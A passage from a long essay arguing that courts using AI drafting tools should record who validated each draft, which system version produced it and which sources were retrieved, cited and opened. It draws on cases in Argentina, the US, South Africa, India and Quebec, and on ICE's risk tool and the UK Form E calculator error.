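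The appeal court overturned the conviction even though the trial judge had signed the decision. The chatbot's sentence was still in the text he signed, and Judge Carina Estefanía took this as proof that his review was defective or never happened. Judge Martín Zacchino accepted that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it, but held that others must also be able to scrutinise it. He could not tell whether the trial judge had used the tool to tidy up his own reasoning or to produce the answer. He also considered whether a subordinate had written the passage, but concluded that it was AI-generated, partly because its "neutral" Spanish was typical of such assistants.

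Judge Hernán Dal Verme checked whether the oral verdict, which the trial judge had delivered before writing his reasons, could make up for the defect in the written reasons. If the trial judge had explained orally why the evidence was valid, the written passage might have mattered less. Dal Verme found only a statement that the trial judge had dealt with the objections.

The leftover sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge could think hard about an objection, write out his answer, have a chatbot polish it and paste the result back without rereading the top line. In that case he would have made the decision himself and proofread it badly. The description of the footage in Point IV is more damaging. It calls the footage evidence "presented and reproduced", but, as Zacchino noted, the prosecution never played it at the trial. Anyone who compared the passage with the trial record would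 have found the mistake, and the judge had presided over the trial. He might have made the mistake without software, but nobody corrected it.

#### The reversal

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, reversed the annulment five months later, on 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, after the prosecutors challenged it. The province's procedural code allows a court to annul a ruling only for a substantial breach of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party, and the court found neither. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not the way he arrived at them. Because deliberation is secret, a judge need not account for the materials he used or discarded. The court sent the case back to a differently composed panel to decide the defence's original grounds of appeal.

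The same ruling requires human control to be real, critical and complete before the judge issues the decision. Judges in Chubut must therefore check the software's output, but a convicted person cannot use an appeal to find out whether they did. Disciplinary proceedings remain possible, since the Esquel judges had referred the matter to the highest court in its supervisory role. Without a record, an investigator would depend mainly on the judge's memory.

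Peralta welcomes the reversal as a middle course, in which using AI does not by itself void a judgment and the focus shifts to whether a human really exercised judgment. His reading is generous, because the court relieved judges of any duty to document the tools they use, and five of his six questions are about the tool and what went into it.

*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) identifies a problem that neither ruling solves. The appeal judges discovered the AI use only because the trial judge forgot to delete a line, so a more careful judge could have delegated just as much without being detected.

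He contrasts Esquel with T-323/2024, a case that Colombia's Constitutional Court decided in 2024. A judge had ruled that an autistic child should not have to pay towards his therapy, and had included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. When the Constitutional Court asked him to explain, he said he had consulted ChatGPT only after making up his mind. The court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision. The parties could see what ChatGPT had contributed, but only the judge's word supported the crucial claim that he had decided first. A draft of his decision saved before the consultation would have been better evidence.

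### Two American chambers

The Esquel judge seems to have used the tool himself. In the two American cases from 2025 mentioned earlier, staff members did, and the judges did not know what had gone into the rulings. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix after lawyers pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words the law did not contain.

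Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. In Neals's chambers, a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. In Wingate's, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both chambers normally reviewed drafts before issuing them, but these two drafts reached the public docket before that review.

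Each ruling had a drafter and a judge's name, but no validator. Software introduced the mistakes, and they reached the rulings because nobody validated the drafts. A docketing system that rejected any order without a named validator would have held both drafts until someone entered a name. Someone could still fill in the field falsely, but a clerk who enters her own name for a check she never made takes a personal risk that she doesn't take by forwarding a file.

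Neals's case also shows why a court should not limit the requirement to drafts that staff declare as AI-assisted. His policy was a ban, and an intern who has broken a ban has good reason to keep quiet. If every draft needs a validator, the check takes place whether or not anyone admits using AI. Wingate came close to this when he told the court administration that a second person would now review each draft and that staff would attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The printouts are a crude review record, but they show that someone looked for the cases.

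### FJL v TGO

A South African appeal later raised the question of what happens if a judge delegates the decision itself. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from an expensive private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge in Johannesburg ordered that the children stay at the private school, then ordered that his decision take effect while the father sought permission to appeal. The father challenged the second order before three judges of the same court. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a list of wrong citations and misattributed quotations in the acting judge's ruling, including a citation to a case that does not exist.

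All three judges dismissed the appeal on 31 July 2026. Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to answer. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute.

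The court did not hold that anyone had delegated a decision to AI, though commentators have given that sentence a lot of attention. *The right to a human judge*, a note by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes the remark as persuasive but not binding. It also explains that such a finding would be hard to obtain, because South African law presumes that judges keep their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be in the drafting process, which is confidential.

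Lawyers on both sides agreed that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references, even though the ruling attributed some of them to her. This suggested that the references came from the acting judge's chambers, but the appeal court had no evidence of who had written or checked the passages. A review record could have confirmed the suspicion against him, or shown that he worked through the case himself but trusted someone else's list of authorities, which is a different but still serious lapse. According to Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Opperman's judgment was to go to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, to investigate possible misconduct.

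Checking is better documented in the appeal than in the ruling under appeal. Opperman notes that the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the father's list, and that she had asked a court researcher to verify it before the hearing. The judgment gives both checkers' roles but not their names. A table lists each wrong reference beside its correction, so a reader could repeat the check. The table has twelve rows, although the judgment refers to eleven discrepancies.

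### Is the judge's signature enough?

Many judges would answer that the file already has the only name it needs. The reasoning of Chubut's highest court supplies most of the argument, although its last premise is only implicit there:

1. Only the judge may decide the case, so the ruling belongs to the judge whoever prepared it.
2. The judge who signs is responsible for everything in it.
3. The parties are entitled to the judge's reasons, not to an account of how the judge reached them.
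4. If the reasons are sound, it does not matter who checked them, and if they are unsound, an appeal will correct them.

If all four premises hold, a separate validator's name adds nothing but paperwork.

The rule that only the judge may decide does not establish who actually decided. The Chubut court itself treats actual human control before the ruling as a requirement, and a signature does not show that this control took place.

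The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a signature does establish who is responsible. Judge Christopher McNall, who sits in the UK's tax tribunal, relied on this when he used AI to summarise documents: "This decision has my name at the end. I am the decision-maker". Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he also said he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate and had not used AI for legal research. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, he explained that the application suited AI because he had no oral evidence to hear and nobody's honesty to assess. His statements show who validated the summaries, what the AI was used for and that he reported checking its output, which his signature alone could not have shown. They are his own account and do not describe how he checked, but a party who doubts a summary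 knows whom to hold responsible and what he says he did.

The premise about reasons is largely correct as a description of the law. Judges in England and Wales generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and judges elsewhere do not usually disclose what their clerks contributed. The parties may therefore have no right to see a review record, but that is no reason for the court not to keep one. A record also need not intrude on deliberation, since an entry such as "The clerk opened all five judgments" does not reveal how the judge weighed them.

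The weakest premise is that appeals correct unsound reasons. Point IV in Esquel read like a competent answer to the defence, and only someone who knew the trial record could see that its claim about the footage was wrong. In the South African case, the father's lawyers checked the citations at their wealthy client's expense. A tenant or debtor without a lawyer would probably have trusted them. An appeal also comes late for someone already in prison.

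A better objection, which Giammalva Bonfigli takes seriously, is that clerks have drafted rulings for generations without anyone demanding a record that the judge read them properly, so software drafts should not need one either. Part of his answer is that a clerk holds an appointment, knows the file, owes a duty of confidentiality and can face questions or discipline. None of this is true of a chatbot, so the human who checks its work is the only person anyone can question. But he concedes that courts have few means of telling whether judges control their clerks' work either, and that an overloaded judge can sign dozens of rulings unread. The missing record is more a gap in the old practice than a reason to go without one for software, and a validator's entry would be useful for clerks' drafts as well.

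Giammalva Bonfigli also proposes a declaration of adoption, in which judges state that they have reviewed the machine's text and accept it as their own reasoning. He acknowledges that this does not prove effective control and only establishes who is responsible if control was lacking. On its own, the declaration would amount to a second signature. It would be more useful with a list of the checks made, because an investigator can test "I compared the interest calculation with the contract" far more easily than "I have reviewed this text".

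### Four hard cases

#### A clerk checks and the judge signs

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered a similar arrangement long before generative AI. In 1999 an arbitrator's assistant, Milo, wrote the first draft of an award, following the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then revised it substantially. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's detailed bill and complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The court disagreed, because the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work. It said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

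By that test, a judge may rely on a clerk's checking, but not for the decision. The record therefore needs to name the clerk as validator of whatever she checked, such as the citations and sums, and the judge as validator of the outcome and the reasons for it. The entry should list the items the clerk checked and show which of her checks the judge accepted without repeating. It should also show that the judge knew the draft came from software, because a judge who thinks a trusted clerk wrote a passage may read it less suspiciously. The entry should name a standing appointee, such as the Designated Officer in India's draft regulations, only if that person looked at this particular draft.

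#### A panel of three judges

On many panels, one judge prepares the draft and the others join it. If that judge used AI, the others may be approving AI-generated text that reached them through a colleague's draft. The record needs to name the preparing judge as the validator of the draft. For each of the other judges, it needs to list the checks that judge made or state plainly that the judge relied on a colleague. It should also show that every judge on the panel knew about the use of AI.

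Separate opinions can help show which judge checked what. In the Esquel appeal each judge wrote one, so readers can tell that Zacchino raised the point about the unplayed footage and Dal Verme searched the oral verdict. Cholila Online (2025), a local news site, reported that Chubut had passed a law, based on a bill drafted by the province's highest court, setting out how each judge on a panel must record individual reasons. That court's reversal in the Esquel case is nevertheless a single text with five electronic signatures, the first at 11:14 and the last at 13:52. The signatures show who agreed to the ruling and when they signed, but not who drafted it or who read the file.

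#### A shared login

If several clerks share one account because the court bought only one licence, or a judge lends a clerk the password for the signing system, the system log will record every action under the account holder's name. For example, if a clerk uses the judge's account while the judge is on holiday, the log will show that the judge approved those drafts. A wrong name is worse than no name because an auditor will believe it.

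The remedy is to give everyone who can validate suggestions a personal login. The EU's AI Act will similarly require named verifiers for face matches. Until the court has personal logins, each person who validates a suggestion should enter their name, role and checks at the time, and the record should keep that entry separate from the account name. If nobody made an entry, the court should mark the validator as unknown. Filling in the judge's name afterwards because the judge is legally responsible would falsely record that the judge validated the suggestion.

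#### A hundred orders in one batch

Courts are tempted to sign orders in bulk when claims are repetitive, and more so when they use software. The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires developed Prometea, a system that suggests outcomes for repetitive cases. Giammalva Bonfigli cites tests in which it allowed staff to resolve 1,000 files in 45 days instead of 174, with 96% accuracy after human review. Even at that rate, about four orders in a batch of a hundred would be wrong, and a single signature on the batch cannot show whether anyone checked for errors.

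Batch signing can be proper, for example when a clerk has checked all hundred orders during the week and left them for the judge to sign on Friday. Even if the judge signs only once, the court needs a separate entry for each order, stating who checked it and what they checked. If staff checked only a sample, the record should identify the orders in it, who chose them, and how. The record should also name whoever decided that the hundred cases were alike enough to treat together, since a case that did not belong in the batch may get the wrong order even if someone checks the wording carefully. The judge's entry should state which orders he or she read. The validator field should be left blank for any order that nobody opened before the judge signed the batch.

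## Which version of the system was used

A court that finds a mistake in one draft needs to know which version of the system produced that draft, so that staff can look for the same mistake in other cases.

### The layers of a version

The version of a system that drafts text has at least four layers, and any of them can change while the product's name stays the same:

- The model release is the particular trained model, which the supplier usually identifies by a number or date.
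- The settings include how much randomness the software allows and whether it may search the web.
- The standing instructions are text that the system sends to the model with every request, before the clerk types anything. The supplier may write some and the court others.
- The document index is the collection the system can search. Its date matters because a judgment added in May could not have informed a draft in April.

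Suppose a court's drafting tool has standing instructions to apply the interest rate in the contract. A debt of 10,000 has been overdue for a year at 12%, so the draft order adds 1,200 in interest. The next day an administrator changes the instruction to prefer the statutory rate of 8%, and a draft for the same claim adds only 800. The product, model, settings and index are unchanged, yet the debtor owes 400 less because the clerk opened the file a day later. Both drafts look reasonable, so a validator who sees only one has no particular reason to suspect a change. A record of the product and even the exact model release would not reveal the changed instruction.

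A version of a risk tool is defined by the factors it counts, the number of points each factor carries, the cut-off scores between low, medium and high risk, and the rule that converts those levels into a recommendation. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has changed all of these in its Risk Classification Assessment, which advises officers whether to detain people arrested for immigration violations. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk*. The table applies the public safety rules to two people, one with two recent offences of driving without a licence and the other with one recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana.

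| Rules in use | Highest score that counts as low risk | Two licence offences | One drug conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to January 2014 | 4 | 4 points, low | 2 points, low |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 3 | 4 points, medium | 4 points, medium |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 3 | 0 points, low | Usually medium |

In January 2014 ICE doubled the points for the person's drug conviction from 2 to 4 and lowered the maximum score for low risk. The person would have stayed at low risk with 4 points under the old maximum or 2 points under the new one. Together, the changes made the person a medium risk, which ruled out a recommendation of release. A record therefore needs both the weights and the cut-offs to explain the result.

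### Why the court must also store the output

Anyone who has the scoring rules and the officer's answers can recalculate a risk score years later, but a court usually can't reproduce a language model's draft, even if it has recorded every layer of the version and kept the clerk's request.

A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. After "The defence is", the model might give "unfounded" a 60% chance and "partly" a 30% chance. The software adds the chosen piece to the text and the model continues from there, so an early difference can change everything after it.

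Small chances of variation add up over a whole draft. If a draft has 500 pieces and a rerun has a 99% chance of repeating each one, the chance of reproducing the entire text is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Many of the differences would be harmless changes in wording, but some could affect the reasoning or the outcome.

A court can reduce the variation by setting the software always to choose the most probable piece, but the text may still not be identical each time. Suppliers' computers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which a machine adds long series of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the choice when two pieces are almost tied. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to rerun it.

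A rerun is therefore weak evidence about what happened. If a defendant alleges that the software proposed rejecting her defence, and the court reruns the request and gets a draft accepting it, the new draft doesn't disprove her claim. The court needs the original text, saved before anyone edited it. Articles 21 and 27 of Brazil's resolution, on model versions and data, don't require a court to save that text.

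### The divorce calculator

Officials in England and Wales once had to trace faulty versions of Form E, the court form on which divorcing people disclose their finances. In some versions of the online form, the calculator for net assets failed to deduct certain liabilities, so someone with debts could appear richer than they were.

Nicola Matheson-Durrant of the Family Law Clinic in Ascot found the fault after noticing a problem with a client's figures, according to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch*. She told The Guardian that no solicitor, barrister or judge in the country had spotted it. The calculator did ordinary arithmetic that anyone could have checked by hand, and this simplicity probably discouraged people from checking.

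The Ministry of Justice learned of the fault on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later. *Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), a minister's statement to Parliament, gives the results of the investigation that followed. The faulty formula was in versions online from April 2011 to January 2012, and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. The versions with and without the fault were all called "Form E".

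Those dates narrowed the search to 36,527 cases with a Form E from the two periods. Court staff reviewed every one and found that 3,638 files, or 10%, contained the faulty version and a wrong figure for net assets. A searchable version number on every form would have spared them much of that work.

The investigation succeeded because the courts had kept the forms, with the wrong totals still on them. If the calculator had shown its total on a screen and saved nothing, the ministry could have identified the months at risk but not the people affected.

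Of the affected cases, 1,403 were still live, so staff could warn the courts before they made final orders. The other 2,235 had closed. The ministry wrote to all the parties in those cases, explained how to ask a court to vary or set aside the order, and waived the fee. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 5A* provides a form, D650, for people who say the error materially or significantly affected their financial order. The minister also decided to disable the calculator while the ministry considered the future of Form E.

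No one knows how many people received an unfair settlement. Vara pointed out that the parties use Form E early in a case and often dispute or replace its figures later. A version record can identify everyone exposed to a fault, but someone still has to read each case to find out whether the fault changed the outcome.

In February 2016 the Justice Secretary, Michael Gove, reported the same kind of fault in Form E1, which people use in some other financial proceedings. *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* describes a search of 459 cases from the period when the faulty version was online. Staff checked whether each form they found was the version with the faulty calculator, and then whether the error was present. They found three. Gove was confident that the search had caught the vast majority of affected cases, but invited anyone worried about their case to write in.

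### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

The error in Form E was accidental, but ICE deliberately changed its Risk Classification Assessment. ICE is an enforcement agency, not a court, but the tool influences who stays in detention until an immigration judge can consider release. An ICE officer enters details about the person, the tool produces a recommendation, and a supervisor accepts or overrides it.

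At first the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor for a decision. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation on 5 June 2017. From then on, the tool could recommend only detention or referral. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

#### How the change came to light

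The public learned of the 2017 change about a year later, when Reuters reported it in June 2018. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a passage quoted in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

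Earlier changes had been just as hard to see from outside. The summary that ICE printed for each person's file gave the risk levels and the recommendation, but not the method behind them. Evans, Koulish and their colleagues spent more than six years on information requests, appeals, a federal lawsuit and a settlement before they obtained the scoring rules. At one stage the department told them it had no records matching their requests for the algorithms. Even the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's detention decisions did not see the tool's results.

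This secrecy still mattered when the dispute reached a federal court in New York, where two detained men alleged that ICE's New York office had almost entirely stopped releasing people. Their expert, David Hausman, had data on thousands of decisions but no version history, so he had to infer from the pattern of recommendations that ICE "appears" to have changed the tool around 2015 and again around 2017. A version number recorded with each recommendation would have shown when the tool changed.

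#### What happened to release rates

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing decisions shortly before and after it. He found that the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Because the change was sudden, a gradual shift in who was being arrested is unlikely to explain the drop.

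Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often after the change, even though the tool was making many more of them. When officers chose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of other changes made to the flight-risk scores at the same time. He also cautions that ICE officers, unlike judges who set bail, answer to supervisors, so a similar change might influence judges less.

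The fall in New York was steeper. According to Hellerstein's (2020) ruling in the detained men's case, *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE released about 16% of people and set bond for another 13% between January 2013 and 5 June 2017. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set bond for under 0.1%. Among people the tool rated as a low danger and a low flight risk, the share held without bond rose from about 53% to more than 96%.

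ICE denied that its New York office had a policy against release and said its officers considered each person individually. Hellerstein found strong evidence to the contrary in the agency's own data, and barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. The software change can't explain the whole fall in releases, since the rate fell by an estimated half nationally and by much more in New York. In 2025, three years after the parties settled, Hellerstein found that the office was breaking the settlement. Newsday reported that between March 2022 and February 2025, ICE released only 0.8% of people there and set bond for 0.4%. Releases had not recovered even though the settlement required officers to document their assessment of each person, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

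The version would still have mattered for a person detained in July 2017, because the tool could not recommend release for anybody at that time. If the file showed a recommendation to detain and a supervisor's agreement, a reader who knew the version would give that agreement much less weight than one who took the two for separate assessments reaching the same conclusion.

The version also affects any count of overrides. ICE designed the January 2014 changes partly so that supervisors would override the tool less often. If the override rate fell, an auditor who didn't know about the new version might conclude that supervisors had become less willing to disagree with the tool, when ICE had moved its recommendations closer to the decisions they were already making.

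### Canada's audit-trail questions

Canada's federal government asks its departments about versions before they start using an automated system. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Audit trails come under procedural fairness, and three of the questions would suit a court's review record almost unchanged:

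- Does the audit trail identify which version of the system was used for each decision?
- Does it show who the authorised decision-maker is?
- Is there a process for logging overrides?

The version question is well framed because it is about each decision. A department that knows only which version it runs today would have to answer no. The question about the decision-maker is less useful to a court because it doesn't cover who checked the suggestion.

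Other questions help separate the layers of a version. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes separate questions on who developed the system and who configured it. Departments must also state whether the model gives a single fixed result or works with probabilities, whether it will keep learning in use, and whether anyone monitors the resulting changes. A court that answered these questions before buying a drafting tool would know whether it could expect to reproduce a draft.

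The questionnaire is weaker as an obligation. A department that earns at least 80% of the 75 points for risk-reducing measures gets 15% off its risk score. It can miss 15 points and still qualify, so it can get the reduction even if it answers no to the version question. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. On the question of whether the algorithm is a trade secret, this presumably lets a department that knows nothing about its supplier's model appear less risky than one that has found out.

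Neither the questionnaire nor the directive it supports binds courts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about clients, such as a decision on a benefit claim, or to make related assessments. A Canadian court could choose to adopt the questions itself.

### When the supplier won't identify the version

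Many courts use standard commercial products, and a supplier may say it can't or won't tell them which version produced a given draft. It may update the model often, or send different requests to different models. It may also regard the details as trade secrets.

A version number doesn't reveal what is inside the version, which weakens suppliers' secrecy objection. A company can keep its weights and instructions confidential and still stamp each output with a code that changes whenever either changes. In a dispute, a judge can decide whether an expert should examine the version behind the code. The expert can do so only if the supplier has kept that version, so the contract should require suppliers to keep old versions.

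Canada has required more than a code. The 2021 text of its directive required departments using proprietary software to obtain and safeguard all released versions of the software's components. The government also kept the right to access and test them for an audit. A national government has more bargaining power than a district court, and the supplier of a large language model is unlikely to hand over a copy. A court could still ask for smaller concessions, such as advance notice of updates and the option to stay on one dated release for a fixed period.

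When a product changes without notice, the supplier may be unable to identify the version used, but the court can still record the parts of the system it controls. It can save the full text of its standing instructions, the settings it chose, and the date of any document index it maintains. For each suggestion, it can also record the product, any model name shown on screen, the exact time, the request and the unedited output. A clerk using an ordinary chatbot could copy most of this into the file in a minute or two.

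A court can also test for changes that nobody announces. It could put the same few closed cases through the tool every week and save the results. The wording will vary between runs even when the system hasn't changed, so staff should run each case several times and compare the substance, such as the interest awarded. If the tool applied the contract rate in every run for months and then switched to the statutory rate, the court would know roughly when something changed, even if the supplier never explained what.

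When the supplier gives no version, the entry should state "version not disclosed" and give the time. A product name alone would suggest that the court knows more than it does. If a fault emerges later, staff can use the times and the original outputs to find the affected cases, much as they did with Form E.

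## Which sources the system and the reviewer consulted

Each version of a drafting tool includes a document index that sets which documents the tool can search. A party who lost because of a missing precedent also needs to know whether the tool found the precedent, whether the draft mentioned it, and whether anyone at the court read it.

### Four lists of sources

A court that promises to record "the sources consulted" could mean any of four lists:

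- The searchable sources are all the documents in the index at the time of the request.
- The retrieved sources are the documents, or parts of them, that the system picked out and passed to the language model.
- The cited sources are the ones that the draft names.
- The opened sources are the ones that a person at the court opened while checking the draft.

Software can automatically save lists of which sources were searchable, which were retrieved and which were cited. A list of the sources the reviewer opened is harder to compile, because a clerk may read a judgment on paper or in another database, where the drafting tool can't log it. Brazil requires a record of automated sources for high-risk systems, but that record would leave out the sources the reviewer opened.

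Retrieval narrows the searchable documents to the handful that the model receives. In a common design, it works like this:

1. Before anyone makes a request, the software splits every document into passages, such as pages, and converts each passage into a long series of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.
2. A clerk types a request, and the software converts it in the same way.
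3. The software scores each passage by how close its numbers are to those of the request, and keeps a fixed number of the highest scorers.
4. It sends those passages to the language model along with the request.
5. The model writes a draft, with citations if its instructions ask for them.

The cut-off in step 3 can remove the most important source. Suppose a tool keeps four passages, and the clerk in the unpaid-debt claim asks about interest on a late loan. Four routine judgments about late loans score between 0.78 and 0.84. The leading case uses the phrase "default charges", scores 0.75 and comes fifth, so the model never receives it. The draft may then get the law wrong even if it describes the four routine judgments accurately.

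Relevant sources can drop out at a later stage even when the index contains all of them. Suppose the index contains all five judgments that bear on the interest in the debt claim. The table shows how many would appear on each list, depending on what went wrong.

| What happened | Searchable | Retrieved | Cited | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search fails, and the model states a rule from its training without naming any authority | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
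| The search works, but the draft states the rule without naming any authority | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The draft cites all five judgments, and the clerk approves it without opening any | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A court that kept only the searchable list would have the same entry in all three cases.

Comparing the lists also helps expose invented authorities. If a draft cites a judgment that the system did not retrieve, the citation came from the request or from the model, which may have made it up. Many chatbots have no list of retrieved cases. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) explains that most public tools do not search a legal database, so they predict what a citation would probably look like. For a leading Ontario case on spousal support, a plausible guess would be "Smith v. Smith, 2018 ONSC 1234", because Smith is a common surname and the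 court abbreviated ONSC issues more decisions than any other in Canada.

### Four invented precedents in Vijayawada

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, relied on four precedents that do not exist. The case, Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao, was a property dispute. The court had sent a lawyer, called an advocate commissioner, to inspect the land and report back. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not followed the High Court's direction to bring a surveyor. The judge dismissed their objections and kept the report as evidence for the trial.

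The defendants' lawyer told the High Court he could not find any of the four precedents by citation or by name. Tilhari, the High Court judge who heard the challenge (*Civil Revision Petition No:2487 of 2025*), asked the trial judge to explain. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed its references were genuine and relevant, and had put them in her order. She looked for them in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and found nothing.

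She said she considered the references relevant, so she had not pasted in the text without thinking, but she had only the tool's description to judge them by. One citation gave its year as 1071, possibly a slip for 1971. She would probably have noticed this if she had tried to look the case up.

On the day she signed the order, a source record would have listed four judgments as cited and none as opened. If the court's software had required her to attach a copy of each judgment before it accepted the order, she would have discovered in August what she learned only after the High Court wrote to her in late September. She does not name the tool in her account, so it is unclear whether the tool retrieved anything.

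Tilhari upheld the order in January 2026. In his view, a court should not set aside an order merely because it mentions non-existent rulings, if the trial judge stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts. He then cited real judgments on how much weight a commissioner's report deserves. The trial judge should have done this research, but the defendants had to go to the High Court to get it.

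The defendants appealed again. On 27 February 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*, two judges of the Supreme Court of India declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report while the appeal was pending. If relying on a fake judgment is misconduct, a judge has a strong personal interest in being able to prove which authorities she opened.

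#### Who supplied the fakes

Accounts of where the four citations came from soon conflicted. In *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, Shrivastava (2026) reported on a May hearing and wrote that a litigant had cited them, but the trial judge's own explanation contradicts this. At the May hearing, the Supreme Court also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side turns up judgments that do not exist.

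The same question arose in July in an insolvency case, where a company law tribunal had relied on fake precedents. The bank swore in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them. According to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*, the bank said in the affidavit that they came from the tribunal's own research. The appeal tribunal had missed them too. The Supreme Court of India set aside both tribunals' decisions in *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), a much tougher outcome than the High Court's in the Vijayawada case.

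A bank has the money to investigate where a citation came from and swear an affidavit about it. The court could establish the same fact at far less expense by noting beside each authority whether a party, a clerk or software supplied it.

### The Quebec fraud judgment

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited case law that did not exist. The judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions.

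Nobody has established that the judge used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) describes the newspaper's report as raising only the possibility. Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) states it as fact, which goes further than the evidence. It is plausible, since the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) acknowledges that several of its judges were using AI tools personally and without institutional oversight as early as 2024, but this does not show that this judge did.

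The false references could have reached the judgment in other ways. A party might have put them in a written argument that the judge trusted, or someone might have garbled the citations of real cases. The list of cited sources would look the same whatever the explanation. A note of who supplied each authority would help distinguish these explanations, and a list of opened sources would show whether anyone had looked for the cases before the judgment was issued.

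The record could also protect the judge. If it showed that the references came from a page of a party's submissions, it would rebut the suspicion of AI use, though not the complaint that nobody checked the references. An entry showing no AI use would be less helpful, because a court's software can't detect what a judge does with a private chatbot.

Lee points out that the guidelines Quebec's courts adopted after the episode do not require judges to disclose their use of AI. She concludes that the only reliable sign of it is a citation that turns out to be wrong, which leaves the losing side's lawyers to check the citations. This sign is becoming less useful as tools improve, because a system that retrieves real judgments may never produce a fake one but can still misread them or miss the relevant one.

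David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, told National Magazine that he catches fakes in lawyers' submissions by asking for the full decisions, not just their names and citations, because a person who has to produce a whole decision must first find it. In 2024 he dealt with one of Canada's first cases of invented citations, in which a lawyer in a family dispute had cited two decisions that did not exist. Judges could apply the same rule to drafts from their own staff, as Judge Wingate's chambers in Mississippi now do with printed copies.

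### What two judges disclosed

In T-323/2024, the case about an autistic child's therapy, Colombia's Constitutional Court set out the duties judges owe the parties when using a chatbot. Under the duty of transparency, judges must make clear that they used AI, how much they used it and where its results appear in the case, so that the parties can examine and challenge those results. Under the duty of responsibility, judges must be able to account for the origin of the information, explain why the tool was suitable and necessary, and verify what it produced.

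The duty to account for origin is harder to meet. The judge in that case had printed ChatGPT's answers in his judgment, but a printed answer doesn't show where the chatbot got its information. If the chatbot answers from its training, the judge has no retrieved sources to disclose and can account for the rule only by finding it in a statute or an earlier ruling. He has then done the legal research himself, and the source he found belongs in the record.

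The ruling does not require judges to list the sources they consulted when verifying answers. A judge could therefore fully meet the transparency duty and write only "I have verified the answers". The parties would have to trust that the judge had done so.

In the British case, *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge McNall described a much narrower use of AI. He was deciding an application about document disclosure in a tax dispute, and used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can access through their own secure system, to summarise the documents before him. He treated the summaries as first drafts.

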